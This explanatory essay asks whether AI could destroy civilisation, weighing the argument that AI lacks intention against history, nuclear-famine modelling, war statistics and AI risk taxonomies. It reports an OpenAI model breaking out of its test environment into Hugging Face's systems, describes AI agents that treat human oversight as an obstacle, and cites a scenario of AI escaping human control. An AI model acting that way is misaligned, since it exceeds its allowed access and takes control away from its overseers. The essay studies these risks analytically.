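# Could AI systems destroy civilisation? Destructive capacity and intentional agency

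## What counts as destroying civilisation, and why intention is disputed

Artificial intelligence (AI) would destroy civilisation if it brought down, or helped people bring down, the institutions, food supply and infrastructure on which present populations depend. Researchers in AI safety, philosophy and security studies disagree about whether this could happen and, if so, how. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, Vold and Harris (2021) trace the idea to the novelist Samuel Butler, who suggested in 1863 that machines might one day hold "supremacy over the world", and to Alan Turing, who warned in 1951 that intelligent machines would eventually take control. In 2023 many leading technologists signed an open letter declaring that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority". ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) cites the letter in *Extinction of the human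 species* and adds that many research leaders think extinction from AI is highly unlikely.

A common reason to doubt that AI could destroy civilisation concerns intention. Destruction on this scale seems to need armies, laboratories and governments working to a plan, and doubters argue that a computer program plans only what people have told it to do. On this view, people might destroy civilisation with the help of AI, but AI would never do it alone. How widely this argument applies depends partly on what "destroying civilisation" means, and writers use such phrases for several different things.

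### Four outcomes

A *global catastrophe* is very great harm on a world scale, whatever happens afterwards. Researchers set different thresholds for it. ÓhÉigeartaigh's review lists one proposal that sets it at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another that sets it at a tenth of the world's population. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a paper on worst-case climate change, requires the loss of a quarter of the population together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food. Kemp and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds are partly arbitrary. They chose 10% to mark a loss with a precedent and 25% to mark one without. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of humanity, while governments, farms and railways kept working. It was a global catastrophe by the 10-million-death threshold, but not by either percentage threshold.

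*Civilisational collapse* is the loss, across most of the world, of the institutions, food supply and infrastructure on which present populations depend. People survive it, perhaps in large numbers. This definition is close to one in *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change*, where societal collapse means a steep decline in a society's capacity to provide food, housing and security. Kemp and colleagues also include state failure, and require the losses to be lasting and fairly rapid. There is no accepted numerical threshold at which decline becomes collapse. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, propose none, and leave each assessor to name the functions that matter and measure their loss.

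Nuclear winter is the standard example of a possible collapse. Smoke from burning cities and oilfields rises into the upper atmosphere and dims the sunlight for years, harvests fail, and famine spreads even to countries that were not bombed. ÓhÉigeartaigh reviews one modelling team's estimate that more than 5 billion people could die after a war between Russia and the United States, and more than 2 billion after one between India and Pakistan. Another team expects less soot and milder effects, so the figures are disputed. Even on the higher estimate, billions of people would survive.

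*Human extinction* is the death of every human being. The usual example is the impact of an asteroid about ten kilometres across, like the one that struck 66 million years ago and probably wiped out the dinosaurs, although some scholars think a few human populations would survive it.

*Permanent loss of human control* differs in kind because it need not involve mass death. Sienicki and Sienicki describe one route, in which people and institutions hand consequential decisions to automated systems one by one, each time for a sensible reason, until officials keep their formal authority but have no practical way to change course. The population might be large and prosperous throughout. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, uses a broader notion, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining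 it is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts that wording and points out that even when control cannot be regained, extinction need not follow. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), enough disruption would deprive people of control over their affairs without any machine acquiring it, and on that reading a collapse would itself be a loss of control.

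"Mass destruction of civilisation" here means collapse. Much of the literature addresses the wider subject of *existential risk*, which covers extinction and any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. That category would exclude a collapse from which the survivors' descendants rebuilt after two centuries, but the definition used here includes it.

The choice of outcome matters because evidence against extinction is easily mistaken for evidence against collapse. The usual reasons for thinking extinction difficult to cause are that people live in almost every environment on Earth, some depend little on modern infrastructure, and survivors adapt. These are reasons to expect that some people would survive, but not that power grids, ports or the grain trade would. Nuclear war is the clearest example. Vold and Harris report that experts give it a relatively low probability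 of ending the species, partly because the explosions themselves would not reach everyone, but they also call it a clear global catastrophic risk.

The point has a simple form in probabilities. Sienicki and Sienicki take some hazardous process F, such as a large war, and define two separate quantities:

- Q_bio = P(no extinction | F), the probability that humanity avoids extinction, given F;
- Q_civ = P(no permanent loss of civilisational capacity | F), the probability that enough of civilisation survives or recovers, given F.

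Suppose that Q_bio is 0.99. Extinction would also end civilisation, so Q_civ can be no higher than 0.99, but it could be 0.9, 0.1 or lower. Studies that cover only extinction, such as RAND's, therefore set no upper limit on the probability of collapse, even if they find extinction improbable. Equally, a persuasive account of how civilisation could collapse does not establish a route to extinction, which would need some further mechanism to reach the survivors.

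### Capacity, agency and the trigger

*Destructive capacity* is how much harm an actor could do with the weapons, organisation and access it has, whether or not it wants to. *Intentional agency* is the ability to hold a goal, form a plan for it and act on the plan. Philosophers usually define this ability in terms of mental states. For example, *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) defines an intentional agent as an entity that can act in a goal-directed way on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.

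A thought experiment in Torres's *Agential Risks* (2016) shows why an assessment of danger has to consider both tools and agents. World X contains many technologies that could wipe out a species, but its inhabitants almost never resort to violence. World Y contains only one such technology, but it belongs to a warlike species. World Y is more dangerous, even though it has fewer of these technologies. Torres concludes that "a tool without an agent isn't going to destroy the world" and that danger comes from the coupling of the two.

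Different people may be responsible for building a destructive capacity, holding it and releasing it, and whatever releases it may not be a person. Nuclear arsenals took states and industries decades to build. The world's arsenals peaked at more than 70,000 warheads in the 1980s, and about 12,500 remained in 2023, some nine-tenths of them American or Russian. Holding these weapons means keeping them in working order, guarding them and deciding who may order their use. Releasing them takes much less effort, since it requires only an order and people or machines to carry it out. The division of effort differs for other weapons. Advances in biology are reducing the cost, skill and equipment needed to make a dangerous pathogen, so small groups may in future be able to build what once took a state programme.

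A *trigger* is an event that releases destructive capacity others have already built. It can be much smaller than what it sets off, and whatever causes it need not own any weapons. Torres imagines a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, that could either "press a preexisting doomsday button or create its own button". Creating a button would require factories, materials and time, whereas triggering an existing one might require only false signals in the early-warning systems that watch for a nuclear attack, an example Torres gives.

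### The no-intention argument

Some philosophers and people in computing argue that machines have no will of their own. University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022) reports that the philosopher Barry Smith and his co-author Jobst Landgrebe hold that there cannot be a machine will, and that every application of AI rests on human intentions. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches the social and economic impact of AI at Stanford, wrote in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (July 2026) that computers have no goals apart from what people instruct them to do. He concluded that humans would be responsible ("that's on us") if an ill-meaning person set an advanced AI to wipe out humanity and it had the means.

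Written out in steps, the reasoning that leads from such a view to a conclusion about civilisation is this:

1. Destroying civilisation takes organised effort.
2. Organised effort of that kind happens only if some agent intends the destruction.
3. AI systems intend nothing.

Therefore AI systems cannot destroy civilisation by themselves.

The argument is valid, meaning that nobody can consistently accept all three premises and reject the conclusion. Suppose that an AI system did destroy civilisation by itself, in the sense that no person intended the destruction. Premise 1 implies that there was organised effort, and premise 2 implies that some agent intended the destruction. By supposition, no person did, so the agent must have been an AI system, which contradicts premise 3. (The proof counts states and other groups as people, and assumes that people and AI systems are the only possible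 agents in the case.) A valid argument can still have false premises, and someone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

The words "by themselves" also make the conclusion narrower than it may sound. It allows that a government or a sect could destroy civilisation with AI as its tool, since the people would supply the intention. Kaplan accepts this. He grants that AI could help to design deadly viruses, and he wants regulation of what people may do with it. The conclusion also allows for AI as a trigger, because Premise 1 requires organised effort without specifying when it takes place or who makes it. If a faulty program set off a nuclear war, the weapons, war plans and crews would all be the product of human effort, and the program would not have destroyed anything by itself.

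Read strictly, the phrase "intends the destruction" in premise 2 requires an agent who aims to end civilisation. A looser reading requires only an agent who means to destroy something, as a commander does when ordering a nuclear strike to win a war. Torres's claim about tools is weaker than either, because it requires an agent but allows the agent to cause the catastrophe by "error" as well as by "terror". Torres thinks far more agents could cause such a disaster by accident than would ever cause one on purpose.

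People therefore disagree about both whether a catastrophe requires intention and whether AI systems have intentions at all. On the first question, Sienicki and Sienicki's central thesis is that catastrophic risk from AI requires neither consciousness nor hostility nor any explicit intention to harm humanity, which denies premise 2 on its strict reading. On the second, people can describe the same behaviour in opposite ways. Kaplan was writing the day after news broke that a model belonging to the AI company OpenAI had got out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a digital library for AI. According to Kaplan, OpenAI had disabled the safeguards and told the model to pursue advanced exploitation, and the model finished its assigned task and reported the results. He takes this as evidence that it had no goals of its own.

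Others would call the intermediate steps goals. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study in which experts answer a survey in rounds and see one another's reasoning, one participant attributed harm to human values "imprinted into the model, not because AI has its own goals". Another considered a system that writes its own checklist while doing a job for people, such as converting a database, and then pursues an item on the list: "That's still an AI goal." *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) counts even a chess program as having a goal, since it prefers winning to losing, and treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree. The disagreement is partly about the word "goal". How much of it is about anything else depends on what an intention is, and philosophical theories differ on that.

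### Three roles for AI

An AI system could figure in a catastrophe as an agent, an instrument or a source of error, depending on where the intention lies. It would be an *agent* if it pursued a goal nobody meant it to have, treated human oversight as an obstacle and ruined the food supply in the process. It would be an *instrument* if a group that wanted a pandemic used it to design the pathogen. It would be a *source of error* if it mistakenly reported a missile attack and officers who believed the report fired back. The no-intention argument rules out only the agent role.

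Existing classifications divide the risks differently. Bengio and colleagues sort them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Their "malfunctions" include both ordinary unreliability and loss of control, so a system that makes a mistake is grouped with one that works against its operators. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) groups accidents with misuse and separates both from AI that adopts goals contrary to human interests. Vold and Harris distinguish accidents, misuse and "structural" risks, meaning the ways a technology changes the political and military setting around it, as an arms race does. Structural pressure acts on people, who may rush a system into a position where it can do harm in any of the three roles, so it is not a fourth role for the system itself.

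An AI system could be a person's instrument at one stage of an event and arguably an agent at a later one. Bengio and colleagues consider the possibility that someone deliberately designs or instructs an AI system to escape human control, out of malice or a belief that such systems ought to be free. At first the system would be that person's instrument. If it kept making and carrying out plans after that person could no longer stop it, the case for calling it an agent would be much stronger, and the person's intention would explain only how the event began.

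## How people came to be able to destroy on this scale

According to the first premise of the no-intention argument, destroying civilisation takes organised effort. Mass death can happen without it. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, and the diseases that Europeans carried across the Atlantic after 1492 helped to bring down whole societies in the Americas, mostly without anyone planning it. Deliberate killing on a large scale, however, has taken organisation. A lone gunman may kill dozens of people. The attacks of 11 September 2001, which a network of militants spent several years preparing, killed almost 3,000. Only states, or movements large enough to act like states, have deliberately killed millions.

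### Orders, factories and railways

War combines violence with coordination. According to *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval*, the two seem contradictory, but political and military organisations direct the violence towards some objective. A leader who wants a war needs a hierarchy to pass orders down, people who obey them, industry to make weapons, transport to supply the troops, and a purpose that persuades everyone involved to carry on.

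The Second World War killed more people than any other war. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) gives a range of 48 million to 85 million deaths, with a middle estimate of 73 million, about 3% of the world's population at the time. Estimates of war deaths vary this much partly because some historians include deaths from hunger and disease and others count only direct victims. In the paper's data, the wars of China's Three Kingdoms period in the third century killed the largest share of humanity, 19%, but those deaths occurred over decades and the figures are very uncertain.

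Killing on the scale of the Second World War took six years and the labour of whole economies. About 16 million Americans served in the armed forces, and American factories built around 300,000 military aircraft. Armies that outran their supplies had to stop. The German advance on Moscow stalled in the winter of 1941 partly because trains and lorries could not deliver enough fuel, ammunition and warm clothing.

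The Holocaust, the murder of Europe's Jews by Nazi Germany and its helpers, depended on organisation in a similar way, although most of its victims were unarmed. Historians estimate that it killed between about 5.1 million and just over 6 million Jews. In January 1942 fifteen senior officials met at a villa on Berlin's Lake Wannsee to settle how the ministries, the police and the occupation authorities would work together. Local officials registered Jews, police rounded them up, and the state railway carried them to the camps and charged a group fare. The regime also gave participants a purpose by presenting the killing as the defence of the German people against an enemy.

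At Treblinka, a camp in occupied Poland, about 30 Germans and 100 auxiliary guards killed between 800,000 and 925,000 people in little more than a year. They forced prisoners to do much of the work. Such a small staff could kill so many people only because thousands of others had already found the victims, imprisoned them and put them on trains.

Industry is the one item on the list above that killers have largely managed without. In Rwanda in 1994, officials, soldiers and militias organised the killing of at least 500,000 people, most of them from the Tutsi minority, in about a hundred days. Some estimates reach 800,000 or more. Many of the killers used machetes and clubs, so the organisers needed a great many people to take part. The political scientist Scott Straus estimated that between 175,000 and 210,000 did.

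### Obedience and refusal

A leader who depends on so many people has to consider that they may refuse. In the best-known experiment on obedience, published in 1963, the psychologist Stanley Milgram had an experimenter tell volunteers to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks. The shocks were fake and the victim was acting, but 26 of the 40 volunteers continued to the last switch, at 450 volts. In later versions, only about a fifth of the volunteers went to the end when the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, and only 4 of 40 went to the end when two actors posing as fellow volunteers refused to continue.

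Critics of the experiment have pointed out that many volunteers doubted the shocks were real. The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that those who continued were motivated less by blind obedience than by belief in the scientific purpose. An hour in a laboratory is also a poor model of a war, so the historical evidence deserves more weight.

Some of the best evidence on how ordinary people come to take part in mass killing is in the historian Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992), which studies a German reserve police battalion in occupied Poland. In July 1942 its commander told his men, who numbered just under 500 and were in many cases middle-aged, to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of the town of Józefów. He offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it, and about a dozen stepped forward. More slipped away or asked for relief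 once the shooting had started. Browning estimated that 10% to 20% of those assigned to shoot dropped out. The others killed about 1,500 people that day.

Fear of punishment explains little of this. Browning notes that defendants in the postwar trials never documented a case in which refusing to kill unarmed civilians brought severe punishment. But the refusals saved few lives, because commanders gave more of the shooting to auxiliaries from elsewhere and used the battalion to clear ghettos and load trains, which its men found easier.

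Refusal has worked better when many people refused together. In October 1943, after a German diplomat leaked the plan to deport Denmark's Jews, Danes hid more than 7,000 people and ferried them to Sweden. The occupiers caught and deported fewer than 500. In late October 1918, German sailors refused to put to sea for a last battle against the British. Their mutiny grew into a revolution, and Germany signed an armistice on 11 November. Germany was already losing the war in both cases, so these cases are weak evidence about what people would refuse to do at the start of a war.

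### How often wars grow large

The largest wars are less rare than one might expect, given how much cooperation they need. In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset statistically tested a claim about the frequency and size of wars, and he set out the analysis again in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019). The claim came from Lewis Fry Richardson, a meteorologist and pacifist who proposed in the 1940s that wars begin at random at a constant rate and that their sizes follow a *power law*. This means that the probability of a war with x deaths is proportional to x^(−α), where the exponent α determines how quickly wars become rarer as their size increases.

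Clauset used the Correlates of War database, which lists 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, and measured each war by its battle deaths. These ranged from 1,000, the minimum for inclusion, to 16.6 million in the Second World War. He estimated that the power law holds above 7,061 deaths, a range that contains 51 of the wars, and that α is 1.53, give or take 0.07. He got the margin of error by repeating the estimate on many resampled versions of the data. When he simulated data from the fitted law, about 78% of the simulated sets differed from it at least as much as the real wars did, so the real wars look consistent with a power law. Their starting dates also fitted Richardson's model, with a new war every 1.91 years on average.

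The exponent becomes easier to read as a frequency. Summing x^(−α) over all sizes from x upwards gives the frequency of wars with at least x deaths, which is proportional to x^(−(α−1)), or x^(−0.53) with Clauset's estimate. For a tenfold increase in size:

frequency of wars of at least 10x deaths ÷ frequency of wars of at least x deaths = 10^(−0.53) ≈ 0.30

Wars at least ten times as deadly are therefore about a third as frequent, and wars at least a hundred times as deadly are about an eleventh as frequent. Of the 51 wars above the threshold, the law predicts that about 15 would have more than 70,000 battle deaths and one would have more than 7 million. The record contains two wars of that size, the world wars. Human heights vary far less. Clauset calculates that if American heights followed a power law with their current average, one American would be as tall as the Empire State Building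 and 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall.

Scholars disagree about whether war has been declining since 1945. Clauset counted the wars with at least 26,625 battle deaths, the largest quarter of the wars in his data. Ten of them began between 1914 and 1939, and only five between 1940 and 2003. To test whether chance could explain the difference, he simulated histories that kept the real starting dates but drew each war's size at random from the real sizes. About 62% of them contained a period at least as long and as peaceful as the postwar one. He estimated that the present pattern would have to continue for roughly another century to be good statistical evidence of a change.

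Cirillo and Taleb looked much further back, at 565 conflicts since AD 1 with more than 3,000 casualties each, and found no trend in the last 500 years, for which records are more reliable. In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller also found no decline in how deadly wars become once they have begun. Writers who see a decline, such as the psychologist Steven Pinker, often divide deaths by world population. Clauset objects that this treats every person on Earth as adding equally to violence, as though doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen deadlier. But his own test has little statistical power because it rests on so few large wars, and he accepts that a moderate change may have gone undetected.

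Clauset thinks human agency plays "a critical role" in particular wars, but that the wider international system limits how much any person or coalition can change the long-run pattern (University of Colorado Boulder, 2018).

The fit cannot predict when the next large war will start, who will fight it or whether a given crisis will spread. It is also unreliable for wars larger than any yet seen. Clauset's model implies a war as deadly as the Second World War about once in 161 years. Extending the power law mechanically would imply a war with 500 times as many deaths, about 8.3 billion, roughly every 4,300 years. That is about everyone now alive, and the formula also allows wars that kill more people than exist.

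Cirillo and Taleb deal with this ceiling by transforming the data before they fit the tail:

φ(Y) = L − H log((H − Y)/(H − L))

Y is the number of casualties in a conflict, L is the minimum number for a conflict to be counted, and H is the world's population. The transformed figure φ(Y) is almost equal to Y for a war that kills a small share of humanity, but it grows without limit as Y approaches H. Cirillo and Taleb fit a distribution with an unbounded tail to the transformed figures, then convert the result back. The resulting average is finite and at least 1.5 times the plain average of the recorded conflicts, so judging by the record alone underestimates the danger.

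No such correction can account for a change in weapons. Only one of Clauset's 95 wars included nuclear attacks, and there were only two. He also counts only battle deaths, but hunger might cause most of the deaths after a nuclear war.

### Famine after nuclear war

In 2022, a team of climate, crop and fisheries modellers published the famine estimates that ÓhÉigeartaigh reviews. They compared wars that would put different amounts of soot into the upper atmosphere, and the table gives their main scenarios. A kiloton is the explosive energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons.

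| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons on cities | Deaths from the explosions (millions) | People without food after two years (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 | 255 |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 | 926 |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 | 1,426 |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 | 2,081 |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 | 2,512 |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 | 5,341 |

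The first five rows describe wars between India and Pakistan. The last describes attacks on cities in the United States, Russia, China, Japan, Germany, France and the United Kingdom. In every row, hunger threatens at least nine times as many people as the explosions kill.

The modellers added the soot to a climate model over one simulated week in May and calculated how far sunlight, temperature and rainfall would fall. They fed those changes into one model of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat and another of ocean fisheries. With 150 million tonnes of soot, the air over farmland cools by up to 15°C, and the crops yield about 90% fewer calories three to four years after the war. With 5 million tonnes, the loss is 7%, which would be larger than any fall since global records began in 1961.

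Estimating deaths from harvests requires assumptions about how people would behave. The modellers assumed that countries would stop trading food, that stores would run out within the first year, and that people would eat half of the grain now fed to livestock. They also assumed that each country would give 1,911 kilocalories a day to as many of its inhabitants as it could, and nothing to the others. The last column of the table shows how many people would receive no food, out of the 2010 world population of 6.7 billion.

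The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If countries shared food equally, wasted none of it and gave all livestock feed to people, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. The modellers left out cold-tolerant crops, greenhouses and foods such as seaweed, which would save lives, and shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would cause more deaths. In the results, Australia and New Zealand suffer much less than other countries, which is one reason human extinction is a separate question.

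Critics dispute an earlier step in this argument. Soot causes lasting cooling only if it rises above the weather, because rain soon washes out the rest. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) compares two groups who reached opposite conclusions about such a war. Scientists at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, the University of Colorado and Rutgers University concluded that it would cause a worldwide nuclear winter. A group at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the first nuclear weapons, found smaller effects and no nuclear winter. The groups disagreed about what kind of fires would burn and how much soot they would send into the atmosphere.

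The Los Alamos group simulated in detail the fires from a war with 100 weapons of 15 kilotons. The fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but the vast majority never rose above the weather layer, which ends at about 12 kilometres. When the group instead started its climate model with 5 million tonnes of soot already at high altitude, the cooling was similar to that in earlier studies. The two sides therefore agree fairly well about the effect of soot at high altitude, but disagree about how much would reach it.

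The climate scientist Alan Robock and colleagues objected that the Los Alamos group had assumed too little fuel and too much wind, had left out the heat that clouds release as they form (which would lift the smoke further) and had stopped the simulation too early. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, the Los Alamos group ran further simulations with a range of fuel loads and defended its wind speed. It accepted that dealing with the heat from clouds would take more work, which matters because the dispute is about how high the smoke would rise.

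The National Academies wrote *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) after the US Congress asked for an independent review. The committee ran no models of its own, gave no death toll for any war, and was not asked to cover radioactive fallout. It judged that the greatest uncertainties were about the fires and their smoke, and about how societies would respond. Nobody has good maps of what would burn in a modern city, and past city fires may be poor guides. The committee also thought some earlier work had assumed too large a war. It considered the use of about half an arsenal more likely than the use of all of it, and its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, compared with 4,400 in the last row of the table.

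In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025) observes that scientists' views differ by employer. Those at universities and civilian agencies have mostly expected severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories have mostly doubted it. Ross sides with the first group and argues that the laboratories benefit from an aggressive nuclear posture. The government agency that runs the laboratories also paid for the National Academies review. These interests are a good reason to check the laboratories' work, but they are not evidence of how high smoke would rise, and Ross acknowledges that the uncertainties are real. A United Nations panel is due to report on the question in 2027.

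If the sceptics are wrong about the soot, famine after a war on the largest scale could be enough to cause collapse across most of the world. Even if they are right, the war would kill hundreds of millions of people and ruin cities in several of the world's largest economies within days. Collapse would then depend on how trade, finance and government withstood the shock, which nobody has modelled well.

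### Effort stored in an arsenal

On the night of 9 March 1945, 279 American bombers set fire to Tokyo and killed about 100,000 people. On 6 August, a single bomber with a crew of twelve dropped one bomb on Hiroshima, which killed between 70,000 and 140,000 people by the end of the year. The second attack needed far fewer airmen because the Manhattan Project had spent about three years building the bomb, employing some 130,000 people at its height.

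*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, estimates that nine states held 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles and available for use, and 4,012 of those were already on missiles or at bomber bases. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert on ballistic missiles, nearly all of them American or Russian. The figures have become harder to check since the last treaty under which Russia and the United States declared their deployments expired in February 2026. The world total is still falling, but only because those two countries are dismantling retired warheads, and the number available for use rose by about 130 in a year.

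The worst famine scenario involves 4,400 warheads, slightly more than the total now deployed and less than half the total in stockpiles.

Building nuclear weapons still takes enormous organised effort, even for states with eighty years of practice. According to Kristensen and Korda, the next American land-based missile, the Sentinel, is at least four years late and will cost about 81% more than planned. Russia's new heavy missile, the Sarmat, is more than eight years late and has failed most of its test launches. Existing weapons last a long time, however. The American Minuteman III entered service in 1970 and will now have to stay in service until at least 2050.

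Launching nuclear weapons takes far fewer people and far less time than building them. An American president can order their use alone, and crews can launch the land-based missiles within minutes of receiving the order. People in the chain of command could still refuse, but there are few of them and they would have little time to think. The organisers of earlier mass killings needed thousands of people to keep cooperating for months or years. The number of people and the time needed for a launch depend on how a state keeps its weapons. China is thought to store most of its warheads away from their missiles, so it would need more of both.

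The first premise is therefore much stronger as a claim about building the capacity to destroy civilisation than as a claim about using it. Scientists, factory workers and soldiers have already supplied the organised effort over several generations, many of them hoping that nobody would ever use the weapons.

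## Whether a catastrophe needs someone who intends it

The second premise of the no-intention argument holds that organised effort destroys civilisation only if some agent intends the destruction. China's Great Leap Forward gives a reason to doubt it. From 1958 the Communist government tried to make the country rich quickly. It moved hundreds of millions of peasants into communes, set many of them to making steel in backyard furnaces, and took grain based on harvest figures that local officials had inflated. The famine that followed killed an estimated 15 to 55 million people, more than any other famine on record. The Chinese state survived, so this was not a collapse, but one of the largest organised efforts in history produced the opposite of what its leaders wanted.

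### Intended, foreseen and unforeseen harm

Philosophers and lawyers distinguish several ways people can relate to a harm they cause. One is to intend it *as an end*, wanting it for its own sake. The Holocaust is the clearest case on a large scale. In mid-1944, when Germany was losing the war, the regime still provided trains to deport more than 400,000 Jews from Hungary in about eight weeks.

People may also intend a harm *as a means*. The American leaders who ordered the attack on Hiroshima wanted Japan to surrender and destroyed the city to bring that about.

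A harm may be *foreseen but not aimed at*. In June 1938 Chinese Nationalist commanders broke the dykes of the Yellow River to stop a Japanese advance. They knew the water would cover farmland where their own people lived. By most estimates, the flood killed hundreds of thousands of people through drowning, hunger and disease.

A harm may also be neither intended nor foreseen. From the 1930s, chemical companies made chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for refrigerators and later for spray cans, partly because they were not poisonous and did not burn. Decades later, in 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, where it shields living things from ultraviolet light.

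One test of whether a harm was a means or a side effect is whether the plan would have failed without it. The destruction of Hiroshima was a means, because the attack would have failed if the city had survived undamaged. The deaths of villagers near the Yellow River were a side effect, because the flood would still have delayed the army if everyone had escaped. Foresight is harder to judge because it comes in degrees and changes over time. In 1958, Mao Zedong's government probably did not expect a famine, but by 1959 it was receiving reports of starvation and continued to collect grain.

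The strict reading of premise 2 requires someone who intends to destroy civilisation, either as a goal or as a means, and a nuclear war between Russia and the United States might involve no such person. Each side's leaders would destroy enemy cities to win or to carry out a threat, and famine in neutral countries would be at most a foreseen side effect. If the higher famine estimates are right, civilisation could collapse without anybody aiming at it, and the strict premise is false.

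The looser reading is consistent with this example, because the leaders did mean to destroy something. Only a collapse in which nobody meant to destroy anything would refute it, and history contains no clear case on a world scale. CFCs may have come closest. In a 2009 simulation by a team led by NASA scientists, continued growth in CFC production destroyed about two-thirds of the ozone layer by 2065. Governments agreed to limit the gases in 1987, thirteen years after the warning about them. The looser reading is therefore a generalisation from a fairly short record, which includes at least one process that might have disproved it.

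### Sorting AI risks by intention

People who classify AI risks often start by asking whether anyone meant the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, considered the usual division into accidents and misuse too narrow and added structural risks, which Vold and Harris also list. A summary by GovAI, a research institute, gives AI's effect on nuclear deterrence as an example. If AI makes a state fear losing its missiles in a surprise attack, the state has a reason to fire them early, even when no system has malfunctioned and nobody has misused one.

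Negligence is also hard to classify as either accident or misuse. In the comments on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader puts negligent but unintended catastrophes somewhere between the two. Another, Rohin Shah, replies that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. The two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. In each, flight-control software relying on a single faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. Nobody at Boeing intended this, but that is little evidence about whether the company could have prevented it.

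*TASRA* (2023), by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, classifies AI risks by accountability. Critch and Russell ask whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted together and whether they meant to cause it, and arrive at six types of risk. Criminals may use AI as a weapon, and so may states. A developer may know that its product damages society and sell it anyway. A developer may also misjudge how large a system's effects will be, or whether they will be good. The remaining type, diffusion of responsibility, poses the biggest problem for premise 2. In this type, many organisations build or use AI systems and the harm comes from all of them together. Each may intend only to stay in business, and no single organisation could have prevented the result by stopping.

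*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) is the largest collection of such classifications. Its March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents, and the team could code 1,480 of them by cause. The team attributed 42% to AI systems, 38% to people, and 20% to both or an unclear cause. It coded 35% as intentional, 35% as unintentional and 30% as unclear or both. People causing harm intentionally account for about 23% of the risks, AI systems causing it unintentionally for about 20%, and AI systems causing it intentionally for only about 8% to 10%.

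These figures show what authors write about, so an idea that many authors copy from one another will score highly. The figures do not measure likelihood or severity, as Slattery and colleagues acknowledge. Their definition of "intentional" is also broad. It covers any expected outcome of pursuing a goal, so it would count both the Yellow River flood and Hiroshima as intentional.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk and found that many describe AI as a rival to humanity, or as a future being with awareness and motives of its own. Few discuss infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. Someone who read only these papers could easily conclude that the danger depends entirely on whether machines will ever have a will.

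### How likely experts think severe harm is

Several members of the repository team also ran a Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, which did try to measure likelihood. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was in the five years to 2030.

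The experts did this for two scenarios. In one, governments and companies carry on as they are. In the other, they make practical and affordable efforts to reduce the risks. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for three of the 24 risks.

| Risk | Business as usual | Practical efforts to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 21.0% | 12% |
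| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The weapons category covers people who deliberately use AI to do harm, while the competition category covers companies and states that may not want any harm but release unsafe systems because they fear falling behind. The experts rated competition somewhat lower, but the margins of error overlap (15.1% to 27.5% for weapons, 12.0% to 21.6% for competition). Dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or at designing weapons, could lead to harm whether or not anyone intends it.

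The experts therefore did not think that catastrophic harm needs someone who intends it. But the study's threshold for "catastrophic" is far below collapse: more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion, which Hurricane Katrina alone exceeded. The report on the study compares its results with those of forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths and produced estimates for 2030 of 0.01% to 0.35%. The experts were also specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and such specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme events than people with a proven record in forecasting.

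### Normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow offered an explanation of how a disaster could happen without anyone choosing it. He developed it after studying the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania.

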